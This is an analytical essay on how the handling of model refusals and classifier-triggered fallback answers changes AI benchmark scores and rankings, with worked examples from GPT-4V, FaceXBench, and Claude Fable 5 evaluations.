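GPT-4V would have overtaken Gemini with only 7 of the 200 points available for celebrity recognition. Scoring its refusals as random guesses would have given it about 75 points and a lead of about 68. Counting every refusal as "yes", as POPE's official code does with unparsed replies, would still have given it 50 points, because "yes" is the right answer to one of the two questions about each image.

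GPT-4V's zero on the celebrity subtask was accurate for someone who wants a model to name celebrities. Fu and colleagues also state that refusals caused the zero, so readers of their paper could correct for it. But the overall ranking doesn't show which model recognized more in the images. Dropping the subtask for all three models is fairer than excluding only GPT-4V's refusals, because MME adds up subtask scores and the other models would have kept points that GPT-4V could not earn.

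### GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat

*An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* compared GPT-4V with the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on 20 questions from each of six datasets. The sample is tiny and both models date from 2023, but the evaluators scored the replies with the usual automatic metrics and also by hand:

| Dataset | Automatic score, GPT-4V | Automatic score, Qwen-VL-Chat | Correct by hand, GPT-4V | Correct by hand, Qwen-VL-Chat |
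|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0% | 85% | 16/20 | 15/20 |
| OKVQA | 5% | 38% | 18/20 | 16/20 |
| GQA | 10% | 40% | 11/20 | 15/20 |
| ScienceQA | 85% | 70% | 17/20 | 14/20 |
| VizWiz | 23% | 36% | 17/20 | 14/20 |
| OCR-VQA | 0% | 70% | 20/20 | 19/20 |

The metrics are exact match for GQA and OCR-VQA, accuracy for ScienceQA, and VQA accuracy for the rest. Marking the answers by hand changes which model leads on four of the six datasets. The evaluators attribute this mainly to GPT-4V's long answers, such as a full sentence about sailboats when the reference answer was "sailboat".

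A difference of one answer in 20, as on OCR-VQA, does not show that GPT-4V was better. But chance can't explain why the same replies score 0% by exact match and 100% when graded by hand. The evaluators had not tuned their prompts and acknowledge that specifying the output format could have helped. A recovery step could also have fixed much of the problem.

GQA was the only dataset on which GPT-4V scored below Qwen-VL-Chat in the manual evaluation, and the evaluators attribute this to GPT-4V's four refusals. Excluding the refusals raises GPT-4V's score from 11/20 (55%) to 11/16 (69%), still below Qwen-VL-Chat's 15/20 (75%). At most four of Qwen-VL-Chat's correct answers were on questions GPT-4V refused, so it got at least 11 of the other 16 right, and GPT-4V could at best have tied on those. The refusals explain the whole gap only if GPT-4V would have answered all four refused questions correctly.

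A different choice of questions could have made refusals matter much more. When the evaluators picked GQA questions containing words about gender, GPT-4V refused 10 of 20. It also refused 4 of 11 questions that mentioned race and 4 of 25 that mentioned age. Under the failure rule, a model that answers only half the questions must be twice as accurate on those as a rival that answers everything to tie with it.

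Some of these refusals were inconsistent. GPT-4V declined to say which side of a photo "the male person" was on but answered the same kind of question about a "female pedestrian". A small change in a benchmark's wording could therefore have changed the model's coverage, and with it the ranking.

### How many refusals would have changed the order?

In some comparisons, the rule did not change which model led. On *HourVideo*, it changed the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead but not the order, and in the audit of eight graders, changing only the parser fallback did not robustly change the ranking. When a paper reports no coverage, readers can at least use the condition for a reversal to work out how many refusals would change the order.

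*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested models on 5,000 four-option questions, nearly all of them about images of faces. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.40% and GPT-4o 50.24%, with replies that matched no option counted as wrong. GPT-4o did badly on questions about age, gender and race because it often declined them. Suppose Gemini answered everything. If refusals were excluded from the score, GPT-4o would come out ahead if it had refused more than about 380 questions. If each refusal were replaced with a random option, GPT-4o would need about 830 refusals to come out ahead, because a random choice is right only a quarter of the time. Narayan and colleagues decided against random choice partly because it can give misleading results when content moderation stops a model from responding.

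GPT-4o had fewer non-answers in *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, where the policy filter blocked 76 of 2,900 questions. Excluding the blocked questions would multiply its accuracy by about 1.027. An accuracy of 60%, for example, would rise to 61.6%, so GPT-4o would pass only models that had been slightly ahead of it.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores this close for four models on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 771 correctly, GPT-5 764, Claude Opus 4.1 762 and Grok-4 758. Grok-4 at first refused six questions with images of identifiable body parts, but answered them when the researchers sent them again with a note that they came from a licensing exam.

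Had the researchers counted the six refusals as wrong, Grok-4 would still have been last. Had they excluded the six questions from Grok-4's average alone, its place would depend on how it did on them after the note:

- If it got all six right, its average over the other 787 questions is 95.6%, and it stays last.
- If it got all six wrong, its average is 96.3%, which puts it ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and almost level with GPT-5.

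The differences among the four models were not statistically significant, so none of these orders is reliable.

The exclusion rule cannot rank a model that answers nothing. *An Exploratory Study* tested four chatbots on 16 urology images in May 2025. ChatGPT and Grok responded to every image, Copilot declined four, and Gemini declined all 16. The failure rule would give Gemini a score of 0. The exclusion rule would divide 0 by 0 and leave Gemini without a score.

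### Substitute answers for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, evaluators disagreed about what to do when another model answers the refused questions. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screen requests for risky topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, while the API, which most evaluators used, returned a refusal. Evaluators using the API could then either have Opus 4.8 answer or count the task as failed.

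The benchmarks in this dispute were mostly text, but substitute answers raise the same problem for questions about images. In the score formula, t becomes the substitute's average score on the refused questions.

Artificial Analysis (2026) included the substitute answers in Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of the best model from another company. Opus 4.8 had answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results from a new version of the index, with a note next to Fable 5's score that it included the Opus 4.8 fallback.

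Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with substitute answers, because the API refused so many requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity. According to DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted the refusals as failures. It has since published both kinds of score for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September:

| Model and benchmark | With substitute answers | Refusals count as 0 |
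|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Opus 5, Vals Multimodal Index | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 81.3% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% |

The overall indices barely changed because few of their tasks triggered the classifiers. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures dropped Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th.

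Both ranks are poor measures of how well Fable 5 itself answers science questions. The 37.6-point gap between the two scores is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself. It got 55.6% of all questions right, which means its accuracy on those it answered was at least 55.6/62.4, or 89%. The exclusion rule would put it near the top again, although fewer of the remaining questions would be on topics that the classifiers block.

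Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough numbers to calculate all three scores for SRE Bench. Another model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks passed. Its score is 10.7% under the failure rule, 22.9% with substitutes and 41.8% under the exclusion rule. The tasks it did alone may have been easier, so 41.8% is not a good estimate for the full set.

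### What a blended score compares

A blended score can still give a fair comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Let m be Fable 5's average on the questions it answered itself, o Opus 4.8's average on the same questions, and s Opus 4.8's average on the rest. If Opus 4.8 does equally well as a substitute and in its own test:

- Fable 5's blended score is k × m + (1 − k) × s.
- Opus 4.8's score is k × o + (1 − k) × s.
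- The difference is k × (m − o).

The substitute answers cancel out, so only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself contribute to the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a blended score of 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place. By this formula, Fable 5's lead on the other 91% was at least 7/0.91, or 7.7 points.

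The substitute answers don't cancel out in a comparison with another company's model, because that model has to answer every question itself, while Fable 5 gets Opus 4.8's results on the questions it refused. Scoring this way makes sense for users who will have the same fallback. To compare the models themselves, the evaluator needs both models' scores on the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help.

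Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, compared results with and without the tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. DeepLearning.AI reports that without those tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. When they were included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 24.0%. GPT-5.5 was ahead both times, but including the assisted tasks widened its lead over Fable 5 from 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points.

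Evaluation software can also treat two kinds of refusal differently. In Inspect, the software from the UK's AI Security Institute, another model answers in Fable 5's place only when a safety classifier refuses. That answer can earn full marks, while a policy refusal that Fable 5 writes itself scores zero. When no substitute model is available, Inspect records the refusal with a code and sometimes the policy area, so the evaluator can still calculate coverage.

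### Substitute answers on visual benchmarks

Vals AI lists MMMU among the four benchmarks on which substitute answers mattered most. It ran a harder version, MMMU Pro, which has about 1,700 questions that combine images and text. In Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), Fable 5 scored 89.31% with substitute answers, which put it first at launch, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 88.27% and Opus 4.8 at 86.59%.

Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by about 18 questions. If Opus 4.8 supplied more than 18 of the correct answers, Fable 5 would fall behind GPT-5.5 when refusals count as wrong. The lead was uncertain anyway, since Vals AI estimates a sampling error of about one percentage point.

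By September 2026, Fable 5 was third, with 13 models less than two points behind, so losing two points would have dropped it to 16th. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the top.

Counting assisted tasks as failures did not change which model came out ahead in one close comparison on the Vals Multimodal Index, which adds tasks with images to finance and coding tasks. The rule lowers Opus 5's score from 73.90% to 73.58% (Vals AI, 2026). The next model, Kimi K3, has 73.42% (Vals AI, *Vals Multimodal Index*, 2026), so Opus 5 still leads by 0.16 points.

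### The same model with different coverage

Fable 5's June results come from a version of the service that has since changed. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a substitute across its products. After the update, Fable 5 could score much higher on GPQA Diamond under the failure rule even if its knowledge of science had not improved.

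The substitute that answers flagged biology requests also changed to Opus 5, so even a blended score can rise without any change to Fable 5.

Coverage can also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model work through a task. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks in a biology benchmark with a harness called Pi and 16.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. If the model did equally well on the tasks it attempted with each, its score under the failure rule would be 64% higher with Claude Code than with Pi. On the benchmarks unrelated to biosecurity, Opus 5 refused more tasks with Claude Code than with Pi, so using the same harness for every model may still favor some of them.

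In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) still used substitutes when it tested Fable 5.1, which scored 66 to Opus 5's 63. It reports that substitutes wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The share of tasks in which they were used would be more useful to readers, because a refused question may need only a short answer, or the substitute may write far more than the original model would have.

Scores on recent leaderboards are close enough that the way refusals are scored could change the ranking. In November 2026, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 70.06%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. On an earlier version of the index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score by 1.02 points. The same drop would move Fable 5.2 to third if the other scores stayed the same. The actual effect could differ, because Vals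 AI has changed the tasks since then and Fable 5.2 may refuse less often than Fable 5.1.
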